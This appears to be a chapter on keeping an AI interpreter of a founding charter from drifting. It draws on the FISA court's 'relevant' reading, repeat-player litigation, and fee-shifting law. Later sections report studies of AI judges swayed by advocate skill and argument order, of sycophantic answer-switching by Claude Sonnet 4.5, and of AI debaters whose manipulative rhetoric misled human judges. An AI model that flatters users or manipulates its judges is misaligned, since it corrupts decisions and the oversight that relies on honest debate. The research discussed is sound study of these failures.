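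In the records case, an official with this power could challenge the reading in ruling 100 even though both sides had accepted it. An Advocate General, by contrast, speaks only while a case is pending. The power would need two changes. First, a successful appeal should require the security office to delete the files that the charter forbids. Letting the parties keep the result makes sense for a doctor, but here it would let the office keep those files. Second, somebody other than the interpreter would have to hear the appeal, since otherwise the official would be asking the interpreter to notice its own mistake.

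### Rulings that nobody argued about

A more modest approach is to let the unargued ruling stand for the parties but give it no authority over later cases. In Webster v. Fall (1925), a member of the Osage tribe sued for payments without making the Secretary of the Interior, who controlled them, a party to the suit. Courts in earlier cases had apparently gone ahead without the responsible official, but nobody had raised the problem. The Supreme Court held that questions that "lurk in the record" without being raised or ruled on don't create precedents.

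English courts have a similar rule. In Kadhim v Brent (2000), a dispute about housing benefit, the Court of Appeal held that a later court needn't follow a proposition of law that an earlier court had assumed without argument or consideration. It added that courts should use this exception only in the clearest cases.

The rule makes Alito's suggestion more attractive than it first appears. A court that states it is assuming the parties' reading, then decides the rest, can settle the dispute without telling anyone else what the text means. Frost was largely concerned with wrong statements of law that bind other people, and an assumption doesn't bind them. But if no party ever has a reason to contest the assumption, the court can keep making it indefinitely. An AI interpreter might rule 200 times on the assumption that "relevant" is broad, and the office would end up with the same files as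 if the interpreter had held that it is.

The records case also shows that the traditional rule is too narrow. The rule covers only points that a court assumed, but around ruling 100 the interpreter expressly accepted that a record can be relevant before anyone knows how. Because the interpreter decided this point and the result depended on it, lawyers would ordinarily treat it as binding. In *A Common Law for the Age of Amici*, Coale (2024) suggests considering who presented a point as well as whether the result depended on it. He notes that when the Supreme Court overruled Roe v. Wade in 2022, one of its reasons was that no party had raised Roe's trimester framework. On Coale's approach, a later court would have grounds for giving ruling 100 less weight if nobody had argued the other side.

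An AI interpreter could apply a stricter version. In each ruling, it would list the charter words it relied on, the meaning it gave them, and whether anyone had argued for a narrower meaning. If nobody had, it couldn't cite that ruling for that meaning later. In ruling 101, it would have to start again from the charter, or from the last ruling in which someone had opposed the office on the same point.

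This could slow a gradual departure considerably. Suppose someone argues for the narrow reading in one ruling out of ten, and later rulings can build only on those. Even if the office wins every time and each ruling widens the class of permitted records by 1%, only 20 of 200 rulings can be built on, so the class grows by less than a quarter instead of more than sevenfold.

The interpreter might unintentionally rely on its memory of rulings it isn't supposed to use, even while citing the charter. Human judges have this problem too, and nobody can make them forget a case. But the court could leave the unargued rulings out of the material an AI interpreter reads. The interpreter's training might still lead it to the broad reading afresh each time, but it would have to defend that reading from the word "only", without 146 rulings to support it, and a reviewer could more easily see how weak the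 defense was.

The list would also have to state correctly which question was argued. If the resident's lawyer had argued only that the new bank branch was bigger than the last one, the entry shouldn't count as an argument about the meaning of "relevant". A token objection shouldn't count either. The three sentences in Mapp would be a poor basis for a rule that binds a city for centuries, and if token objections counted, the office could hire a weak opponent to turn its preferred reading into a precedent.

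This approach would make decisions less predictable. Two residents with identical files might get different answers if the interpreter reconsiders the clause between their cases, and the office couldn't be sure which files it may keep. The court could limit this by counting how often the interpreter relies on each unargued reading. After the tenth time, for example, the court would have to appoint an advocate for the other side and settle the question properly.

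## What one-sided hearings missed in the US surveillance court

For seven years, judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret US court, relied on a very broad reading of the word "relevant", and nobody appeared before them to argue against it. Congress created the court in 1978 to decide when US agencies may carry out surveillance for intelligence purposes. Its eleven judges are federal trial judges who also serve on the court for a single seven-year term. Its hearings are usually ex parte, meaning that the court hears only the government's side.

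Patel and Koreh explain in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* that one-sided hearings worried some members of Congress from the start. The comparison with ordinary search warrants, which judges also issue without hearing the suspect, reassured most of them. But the target of a search warrant can often challenge it later. The comparison became much weaker when the court moved from orders about individual suspects to programs that affected millions of people, nearly all of whom would never learn about the programs.

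### From "relevant" to nearly every phone call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask the court to order a company to hand over "any tangible things". A later amendment required reasonable grounds to believe the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". A threat assessment is a preliminary look for possible dangers, which FBI agents can begin without any specific facts.

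On May 24, 2006, the court first authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone records in bulk under this section. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Each order lasted about 90 days. By the time the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the surveillance court had renewed the program 41 times.

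The NSA put the records in a database. Its analysts could start with a phone number they reasonably suspected was linked to a terrorist group and look up every number in contact with it. They could then look up the contacts of those numbers, and until 2014 they could do a third round. If each number had 100 contacts, three rounds would reach about a million numbers. The government argued that it needed all the records because it couldn't know in advance which ones would reveal an unknown accomplice.

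In the invented records case, the reading of "relevant" widened a little with each ruling. In the surveillance court, most of the widening came in the first order, so a reviewer who compared each later order with the one before would have seen almost no change. The first order mostly repeated the words of the statute and did little to explain the wider reading. When the court later listed the opinions in which its judges had given reasons for the bulk orders, the earliest dated from August 2013, after the program had become public.

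### Two readings of the same words

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published an order to the phone company Verizon that Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, had leaked. Six days later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued. In May 2015 the Second Circuit held that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Seven weeks later, Judge Michael Mosman disagreed in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2015).

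| Question | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Second Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes records "relevant"? | The NSA needs the whole collection to find unknown contacts of known terrorists, which is enough to clear a "low statutory hurdle". | Records must bear on a particular inquiry. It isn't enough that they might help a future one. |
| Which "authorized investigation"? | The FBI's existing investigations of various terrorist organizations. | The government hadn't named one to which the bulk records were relevant. In effect, it treated all counterterrorism as a single investigation. |
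| Does the exclusion of threat assessments rule the program out? | No. Every search starts from a number already under suspicion. | Yes. Collecting records before any inquiry exists is even further from an investigation than a threat assessment is. |
| What limits the reading? | Rules about how the NSA may search, keep and share the records. | Nothing. The same argument would cover everyone's financial and medical records. |

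Both courts accepted a comparison with grand juries, which can demand large sets of documents even if most turn out to be useless. The government cited a case in which Western Union had to produce more than two years of applications for money orders above $1,000 from its main agent in Kansas City. The Second Circuit replied that every such demand it knew of was limited by the facts of an investigation or by a fixed period, while the phone orders covered everyone and had no foreseeable end.

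The appeals judges had described the records as held in reserve for some hypothetical inquiry. Mosman's best answer was that the NSA's computers went through the entire database every time an analyst ran a search. That corrects the judges' description of the program but doesn't limit which records count as relevant. If records become relevant because an agency has a tool that searches all of them, a better tool makes more records relevant. The appeals court's reading fits the statute better because it gives some meaning to "authorized investigation" and to the exclusion of threat assessments.

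### Did hearing both sides make the difference?

The Second Circuit suggested in a footnote that it may have disagreed with the surveillance court "at least in part" because it had heard both sides. Judge Robert Sack gave an example in a separate opinion. In 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The trial judge, Murray Gurfein, showed little sympathy for the newspaper during the public part of the hearing. In the closed part, the newspaper's lawyer pressed the first government witness to say exactly what in the papers was dangerous and why. Gurfein's questions then became more skeptical, and he ruled for the newspaper.

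This looks like the correction that Fuller hoped for, though Sack took the story from later histories. Gurfein had to decide a question of fact, whether publication would do serious harm, while the phone case depended on the meaning of a statute. The evidence that advocates changed the outcome is weaker in the phone case.

The leak provided both evidence about the program and an opponent who could challenge it in court. Earlier in 2013, the Supreme Court had turned away people who feared surveillance under another law, because they couldn't show that the government was monitoring them. The ACLU could sue because the leaked order covered its own phone company. The broad reading of the law had stood for seven years in secret, and an appeals court rejected it less than two years after the leak.

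A reviewer also found the problem before the appeals judges did. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency within the executive branch, concluded that the program was inconsistent with Section 215. The Second Circuit borrowed several of its arguments. The board had held a public workshop at which a former surveillance judge criticized the system, but it reached its conclusion by comparing the program with the statute, without a hearing in which two sides argued before a judge. This is some evidence that a capable outsider who checks the statute can notice when a program departs from it, even without such a hearing.

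William Pauley, the trial judge in the ACLU's lawsuit, also heard both sides, but he ruled for the government in December 2013 and wrote that relevance "has a broad legal meaning". Counting Mosman, five judges considered opposing arguments about the word in these two cases. Three of them, deciding together, rejected the government's reading. The surveillance court had approved the program 42 times by then, mostly after hearing only the government.

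Those figures are consistent with the idea that opposition helps, but the two groups of judges may have differed in other ways. The Chief Justice picks the surveillance court's judges. They then spend much of their time there reading about terrorists and spies, and they might have favored the government's interpretation even if an opponent had appeared in 2006.

Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a second disagreement of this kind, over Section 702, a 2008 law that lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their correspondence with Americans. The same New York appeals court supported the argument that officials need a warrant to search this material for Americans in 2019, and a trial judge in the same region did so in 2024. The surveillance court has rejected that argument. This example adds less evidence than it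 might, because the contested rulings again come from New York.

### The surveillance court hears the other side

Mosman's ruling comes closest to a direct test, because he read the opposing arguments before he decided. He let the lawyer Ken Cuccinelli and the campaign group FreedomWorks take part as amici, and considered a brief from the Center for National Security Studies. He refused their requests for more briefs and a hearing. He noted that the court was "by no means writing on a blank slate", and adopted the reasoning of colleagues who had already approved the program.

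This was an imperfect test, because Mosman could have approved the program whatever he thought "relevant" had meant in 2006. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed on June 2, 2015, banned bulk collection but delayed the ban for 180 days, until November 29. But Mosman also said that he disagreed with the appeals court's analysis, "especially in view of" the new law. So one round of written opposition, after nine years of one-sided approvals, did not change the surveillance court's reading of "relevant".

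The appeals court couldn't make the surveillance court change its position, because its rulings don't bind that court. It had also declined to order an immediate halt to bulk collection, since Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating a replacement. Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 through legislation. If an AI interpreter with the final say rejected a better argument, people might similarly have to amend the charter to override it.

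### Amici by invitation

After the leak, members of Congress proposed a permanent advocate who could join any case, ask the court to reconsider old orders, and appeal. John Bates, a former presiding judge of the surveillance court, argued against this. Government lawyers who appear alone have a special duty to disclose facts that hurt their case, and he thought agencies would share less information with the court if an independent opponent could also see it.

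Later events made that duty look less reliable. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI got permission to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's campaign. Chin recounts in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* that a different judge approved the first application and each of the three renewals, every time hearing only from the government. The Justice Department's inspector general later found "so many basic and fundamental errors" in the applications, which had also left out facts in Page's favor. The errors would probably have stayed hidden if the investigation hadn't caused a political fight.

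Congress settled for amici appointed by the court. The 2015 law requires the court to appoint one when a case presents a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds an appointment "not appropriate". Patel and Koreh counted 17 appointments in 13 cases over about five years. Between 1979 and the leak, the surveillance court and its appeals court had together accepted only two amicus briefs, both in one case.

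Patel and Koreh call the overall record "mixed at best", partly because amici were missing from some important cases. In June 2015 Judge Dennis Saylor had to decide whether the USA FREEDOM Act had revived Section 215, which had expired a day before the Act passed. He agreed that the question was novel or significant but did not appoint an amicus, because he thought it had only one reasonable answer. In December 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan interpreted the new law's main limit on collecting phone records, apparently without considering whether to appoint one. The court also approved Section 702 surveillance for 2016–2017 without an amicus. John Cline, a defense lawyer on the list of amici, resigned after more than two years without a case.

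Saylor may have been right about his question, since Mosman considered the opposite argument 12 days later and gave the same answer. But judges who have made up their minds too early will also think there is only one reasonable answer, so a judge's confidence is a poor reason not to hear from an opposing advocate.

When amici did appear, the court mostly rejected their legal arguments. According to Patel and Koreh, it forced changes on the government only when overwhelming evidence showed that agencies had broken the rules, and most of those changes were modest. But the court had to answer the amici's arguments, and outsiders could criticize the answers that became public. The 2015 law also requires officials to review significant rulings for release. The public saw only six of the two courts' decisions before the leak, and 45 in the years after the law passed.

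These results don't show how often the amici were right. Patel and Koreh judge the reform partly by whether the court became less likely to side with the government, which measures the amici's influence. If some of the government's readings were correct, a good court would have rejected some of the amici's arguments. Briefs are publicly available from only six of the 13 cases.

Because the proceedings are secret, Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former judges from the surveillance courts and three former senior government lawyers. He found that amici had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence, which answers a common objection to them. But they had done little for privacy, and he doubted that small changes would help much. He proposed a permanent special advocate who would oppose the government in court and audit applications after the court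 approved them, which might have caught the errors in the Page case.

### The rules after 2024

When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it required the court to appoint an amicus for its yearly review of Section 702 surveillance, unless the court finds that this is inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, objects that the law favors amici with expertise in both privacy and intelligence collection, and so favors former officials. It also complains that amici can't appeal or see all the relevant information. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases.

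The yearly reviews may soon stop. Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but existing orders remain valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026), so collection can continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The rules on amici are in a different part of the surveillance act and apparently still apply. In February the court added two lawyers to its list of eligible amici, which now has ten names (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*). A reform bill proposed in the House in April had a section on amici, but in late November Congress was still arguing over whether to renew Section 702 and whether to require warrants.

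Another change from 2024 matters more for an AI interpreter. Under the U.S. Code, an amicus must now "be limited to addressing the specific issues identified by the court". If this rule and the yearly renewals had both existed in 2006, an amicus could have challenged the reading of "relevant" only if the judge already considered it an open question, and the judge would have had less reason to do so with each renewal. A court with a founding text could instead let the advocate choose which words to argue about.

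## Does the stronger advocate win regardless of the merits?

An advocate who can choose which words to argue about may still lose to a more skillful one. A judge's persuadability is how much the advocates' skill affects the judge's decisions, whichever side they argue. Judges need some persuadability, because advocates can't help a judge whom no argument could move. But if an AI interpreter's rulings depended mostly on skill, the meaning of the charter would depend on who had the better advocate.

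In human courts, litigants who appear repeatedly also have an advantage that doesn't depend on how well their lawyers argue, because they can influence which cases the court decides.

### Litigants who come back

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) contrasts "one-shotters", such as someone injured in a car accident, with repeat players, such as the insurance company on the other side. The insurer has specialists and can risk losing any one case. It can plan for the rules that will apply to later cases as well as for the current one. One-shotters such as parents fighting over custody of their only child have little reason to care how the ruling affects other families.

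Settlements usually create no precedent, so a repeat player can settle the cases likely to produce a rule against it and fight the rest. Galanter quotes Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a law requiring good faith. The manufacturers could settle with dealers whose facts were strong and fight the others. They could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted guidelines for the future, while the dealers mostly wanted money. As a result, the courts heard a series of cases that favored the manufacturers.

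The security office in the records case could do the same by quietly deleting the files of residents with strong cases. Suppose 100 residents challenge the office, and a fair interpreter would rule for the resident in half the cases. If the office predicts the result correctly 80% of the time and settles whenever it expects to lose, it settles 40 cases it would have lost and 10 it would have won. The interpreter decides the other 50, and the office wins 40 of them. Later readers of the rulings will find four precedents for the office for every one against it, although the interpreter was unbiased and the advocates may have been equally good.

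Galanter doesn't think this is the main influence on how rules develop, because judges have their own traditions and preferences. He also notes that the parties to a lawsuit seldom disagree about what the rules are. Parties before an interpreter of a founding text would disagree about the rules much more often.

### Counting who wins

Researchers have tested Galanter's theory by counting how often different kinds of litigants win, with mixed results. *Do The "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* covers 5,904 cases from 16 American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties, especially large government bodies, had an advantage, but it was generally small. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead Over Time* found a much larger advantage in the federal appeals courts between 1925 and 1988, even after allowing for the judges' ideology.

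In *Does Privilege Prevail?*, Haynie, Randazzo and Sheehan analyzed more than 15,000 decisions by the high courts of six countries, including India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They found that richer and better-organized parties have some advantages, but that these alone don't explain the results. *A Classic at 25*, a 1999 review, argued that nobody had yet shown that being a repeat player matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead.

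Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, found that lawyers for the federal government had appeared in an average of 56.6 earlier federal appeals, compared with 10.6 for lawyers for large corporations. The medians were much closer, at 19 and 5, so a few veterans account for much of the gap. Szmer and colleagues concluded that repeat players hire better lawyers, and that these lawyers add to their success.

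Win rates are hard to interpret, though. A party that settles its weak cases will win a larger share of the rest, even with mediocre lawyers. Galanter reports that the Solicitor General, who represents the US government in the Supreme Court, approved appeals in only about a tenth of the cases that the government had lost and could have taken to the Court. The government's opponents appealed nearly half of their losses. The government won about 70% of its appeals, but this could be because it argued well, chose its cases well, or was right.

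### Every fifth murder defendant

Separating the lawyer's effect from the merits requires assigning lawyers to cases without looking at the cases. Philadelphia did nearly this from April 1993, when it began sending every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to its public defenders, while judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

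Of the defendants initially assigned a private lawyer, 26.2% received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those assigned a public defender. The effect of having a public defender must be larger than this gap, because many defendants changed lawyers early on. By the formal arraignment, only 59.2% of those assigned a public defender still had one, and 15.5% of those assigned a private lawyer now had a public defender. The initial assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants. Dividing the 6.7-point gap by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 percentage points.

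After controlling for criminal records and other differences, Anderson and Heaton estimate that a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. They also estimate a 19% drop in murder convictions, but this result is less certain because it is statistically significant only with the controls and wouldn't remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

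About 80% of each group were convicted of at least one charge. The public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that these clients avoided the worst sentences by accepting deals on lesser charges. So the public defenders may have helped mostly through preparation and negotiation, and less by persuading judges and juries.

The study also can't show which sentences were right. They may have been too harsh for the private lawyers' clients or too light for the public defenders' clients. But the two groups had similar cases, so the sentences depended on something besides the merits.

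### Four AI advocates before AI judges

With AI systems, researchers can repeat the same dispute thousands of times and change only the advocates. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did this with 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. They therefore had no independently known correct answers to score the AI judges against.

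Four AI models served as advocates: GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Each wrote ten arguments for each side of each case, with a 300-word limit per argument. For half of the arguments, the advocate saw only the facts and the legal question. For the other half, it also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. Suttle and Lillis then drew a case at random, drew an argument for each side from two different advocates, and asked AI judges who should win. They tested 20 judge set-ups in about 24,000 trials. Some of the set-ups were the same model with more or less time to reason.

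Their measure of persuadability compares how often two advocates beat each other. If the first wins m₁ times and the second wins m₂ times in n trials, the score is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. For example, if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Because the advocates were assigned sides at random, a score well above 0 shows that the judge was responding to the advocate.

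All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, won between 63% and just over 90% of the time against the weakest, usually GPT-4o.

At a win rate of 75%, switching from the weaker advocate to the stronger one would raise a randomly chosen party's chance of winning from 25% to 75%. But these cases were deliberately difficult, and in an easy case a competent judge should reach the same answer whoever argues it.

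In the experiment, the stronger advocate's advantage helped both sides equally, but in the records case the office would have the stronger advocate every time. Suppose the merits are evenly balanced in each of 200 disputes, each win for the office expands the class of permitted records by 1%, and each loss reverses one such expansion. If the office wins 75%, the class grows to 2.7 times its original size. Even if it wins only 58%, the class grows by more than a third.

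### Judges who can't tell arguments apart

Earlier research found that larger models are harder to persuade, but some of the lowest scores here came from small models. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest score when it did minimal reasoning.

A judge could get a low score because it relies on its own analysis of the case, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and in effect guesses. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to find out which. In the first, they repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the two sides in the opposite order. In the second, they asked each judge to decide the cases without hearing any arguments, then gave it a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result.

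The table shows six of the 20 set-ups. The first column of figures comes from trials in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question.

| AI judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Reversing the order changes the result | One-sided argument changes the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
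| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for the later tests, so its last two figures come from Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

GPT-5.1 usually kept its own answer when given only the opposing argument, whereas Magistral Small nearly always switched, even though the two look equally persuadable in the first column. GPT-5 nano behaved much like Magistral Small. It accepted almost any single argument, and when given two opposing ones, its choice often depended on which came first. It looked hard to persuade only because the two opposing arguments swayed it about equally.

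Across all 20 set-ups, reversing the order of the two sides changed between 11% and 58% of the results. Some judges leaned toward whichever side came first, and others toward whichever came second. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order has an effect beyond the models' ordinary randomness, but their evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it heard no arguments, so two identical runs should disagree in at most about 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18% of its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases, and the 11% of its results that changed may be noise.

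The one-sided test also raises a problem for an interpreter that announces its intended reading and invites objections. When Suttle and Lillis reminded Claude Sonnet 4.5 of its earlier answer before giving it the opposing argument, it changed its answer 55% of the time instead of 11%. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when reminded. An interpreter that behaved like Claude might abandon a correct reading just because somebody objected to it. Suttle and Lillis think that hearing two sides largely removes this problem, since the model can't agree with both. The interpreter should therefore hear someone defend its announced reading as well as someone attack it.

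### Substance or style?

If the stronger advocates won by finding better legal points, the judges were right to follow them, but if they only wrote more smoothly, the losing parties have good reason to complain.

Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal substance matters. In one test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against another copy of itself, and only one copy saw the summary of arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of two advocate models and four judges. By chance, that would happen once in 256 attempts. But the advantage was usually small, with win rates between 51% and 68%.

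The models were also generally easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones. AI models probably know American law better, so this could mean that the better advocates made better use of legal knowledge. But the difference between countries was statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

Other results suggest that the AI judges were also responding to something else. Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side, and asked which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the AI judges did. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, slightly more than the 90 expected by chance, so human opinion isn't a very reliable guide to quality here either.

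Arguments based mainly on the wording of the law did better than those based mainly on its purpose, which is mildly encouraging for a court with a founding text. This doesn't prove that the judges care about wording, because an advocate may turn to purpose when the wording is against them and would probably have lost anyway.

Suttle and Lillis can't say how much of the effect comes from substance and how much from style. They also didn't assess whether hearing arguments improved the decisions, or compare the AI judges with human ones.

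### People who judge AI debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges, rather than an AI interpreter, on questions with known answers. They asked 369 people to read a debate between two AI systems about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used manipulative rhetoric, sometimes the side with the right answer and sometimes the side with the wrong one.

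Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric moved people's verdicts toward the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). Both sides worked from the same evidence, and the opponent could reply. None of the four techniques they tested had a statistically significant effect on its own. They picked debates that were likely to sway a judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

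When one side of a debate used manipulative rhetoric, only 30% of readers could say afterwards which side it was. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. People may resist manipulation once they notice it, or those who already distrusted a side may have been quicker to call it manipulative.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier. In the tavern experiment from the 1970s, by contrast, the last speaker had the advantage.

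### Can a court make the advocates equal?

The obvious remedy is to give both sides identical AI advocates, which would be a strict form of equality of arms. None of these experiments tested whether this leads to better decisions, but the match-ups between copies of the same model show that identical advocates aren't equal if one has more information. The office's copy would have access to the office's files and its arguments in earlier disputes, unless the court made the office share them. Both copies would also need to be allowed the same amount of searching.

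The office might still hire its own lawyers. A court-supplied advocate would then guarantee the resident some minimum level of skill, but wouldn't make the two sides' skill equal. To do that, the court would have to let only its own advocates address the interpreter, and many people would object to losing the right to choose their lawyer.

If the court can't make the advocates equal, it can at least find out when the difference between them decided the case by holding the hearing twice, with the advocates switching sides. If the same advocate won both times, the ruling would have depended on the advocate rather than the charter. Human lawyers could hardly switch sides with real clients, but AI advocates could do it cheaply. An advocate who wins 75% of such hearings must win from both sides in at least half of the disputes, so the court would need another way to settle many difficult cases.

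Reversing the order of argument works similarly. Suttle and Lillis showed that it detects unstable results, but they didn't test whether discarding those results makes the rest more accurate. If a court accepted only rulings that survived a reversal, and its interpreter was as consistent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, someone else would have to decide about 11% of hard disputes. A ruling could also survive a reversal because the interpreter was wrong both times.

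Length limits look less promising. Every argument in Suttle and Lillis's experiment had the same 300-word limit, and the advocates' results still differed. They ran no trials without a limit, so it may have reduced the differences somewhat. In Liu and colleagues' study, saying more moved verdicts by an estimated 11 points, the largest effect of the four techniques, though the effect could have been due to chance. A limit can also hurt the side with more to explain. The office can cite 146 rulings in one sentence, while the resident's advocate may need several pages to show the errors in them.

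Public funding would help residents who can't afford an advocate, but Philadelphia's experience shows that the method of payment matters too. The city paid for both public defenders and appointed lawyers. The defenders had salaries and worked in teams of two, with investigators. For a case that went to trial, the appointed lawyers received a flat $2,000 that covered preparation and the first half-day in court. In federal murder cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors didn't have permission to seek it, the median preparation time was 436 hours. A Philadelphia lawyer who prepared for that long would have earned less than $5 an hour. Anderson and Heaton's interviews suggest that the appointed lawyers prepared less because of how they were paid. An AI advocate doesn't need a wage, but giving every case the same fixed computing budget could similarly leave the hardest ones underprepared.

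Even perfectly matched advocates would leave the office with some of its advantages. An interpreter that follows precedent would probably still rule for the office at ruling 147, and two copies of the same model might both overlook the best argument against doing so. If the model favors the broad reading, the copies may not argue equally well, given what Carro and others found about AI debaters arguing against their own beliefs.

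Equal skill also wouldn't stop the office from choosing its cases. The court could reduce this advantage by publishing every settlement. Galanter mentions that settlements in car accident cases influence later ones because lawyers for injured people share information. A single public AI advocate that represented every resident and remembered every dispute would also be a repeat player, and would know about the promise the office made in the sixtieth case. But if the office offers to delete a resident's file before the hearing, an advocate loyal to that resident will usually have to recommend accepting, and the interpreter will never hear the argument.

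## Who brings the challenge, and who pays?

When a departure harms many people slightly, often none of them has enough reason to challenge it. Suppose the security office keeps the records of 20,000 customers of one bank branch, and each customer would pay $20 to have them deleted. A challenge costs $30,000 and has an even chance of success, so it is worth $200,000 to the customers as a group but only $10 to each of them. They could cover the cost by contributing $1.50 each, but each would do better to let the others pay.

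Lawmakers have tried to encourage challenges that no one would otherwise bring by making the loser pay the challenger's lawyer, offering the challenger a share of the money recovered, and letting anyone bring a case.

### Making the loser pay

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) traces this "American Rule" to 1796. By the early 1970s, some federal courts were making an exception for a "private attorney general", someone who sues to enforce a law for the public's benefit. One appeals court ordered the company behind the Alaska oil pipeline to pay part of the legal fees of environmental groups that had fought the project. In *Alyeska Pipeline* (1975), the Supreme Court reversed that order because only Congress could create such an exception.

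Congress did so the next year for civil rights cases. Under 42 U.S.C. § 1988, a court may award a reasonable attorney's fee to the "prevailing party", and two later cases narrowed its meaning. In Buckhannon (2001), a care home sued over a West Virginia rule, which the state legislature then repealed. The home sought fees, arguing that its lawsuit had prompted the repeal. The Supreme Court refused them because no court had ordered the change.

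Lackey concerned Virginia drivers who lost their licenses because they hadn't paid court fines. In December 2018 a judge ordered the state's motor vehicle commissioner to stop enforcing the law against them until the trial. About four months before the trial date, the commissioner asked the judge to put the case on hold, arguing that the legislature would probably repeal the law. He also lobbied for the repeal, arguing that it would end the lawsuit and save his department "costly legal fees". The legislature repealed the law in April 2020, and the Supreme Court later held, 7 to 2, that the drivers couldn't recover their legal fees because they had won only a temporary order, and a party prevails only if a court grants lasting relief.

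The drivers had warned that officials would deliberately end cases to avoid paying. Chief Justice John Roberts thought this could happen in only a few contexts, because a claim for damages survives a change of policy. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that it had happened in this case. She added that the rule also encourages waste, because a plaintiff who already has everything they wanted must keep litigating to get paid.

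Jackson cited research by Albiston and Nielsen suggesting that Buckhannon had discouraged public interest groups and private lawyers from taking civil rights cases. The majority was not persuaded by a survey in which such groups reported on themselves. Surveys like that are a poor guide to how many cases were never brought, and they don't show how many of those deserved to win, but lawyers probably took fewer cases once they were less likely to be paid.

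The Lackey rule would let the security office avoid paying a lawyer's fees by deleting the file to end a challenge early. Suppose a resident's lawyer would win half of all challenges, but the office ends half of those winning cases this way. The lawyer gets paid in one case out of four, so they need a fee of four times the cost of a case to break even. American courts generally don't raise fees to cover the risk of losing. A founding-text court could instead copy the Freedom of Information Act, which, as Roberts pointed out, lets people recover fees when their lawsuit leads an agency to change its position voluntarily.

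### A share of the money

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly cheats the federal government out of money pay three times the loss, plus penalties. It also lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Lawyers call this kind of suit a qui tam action.

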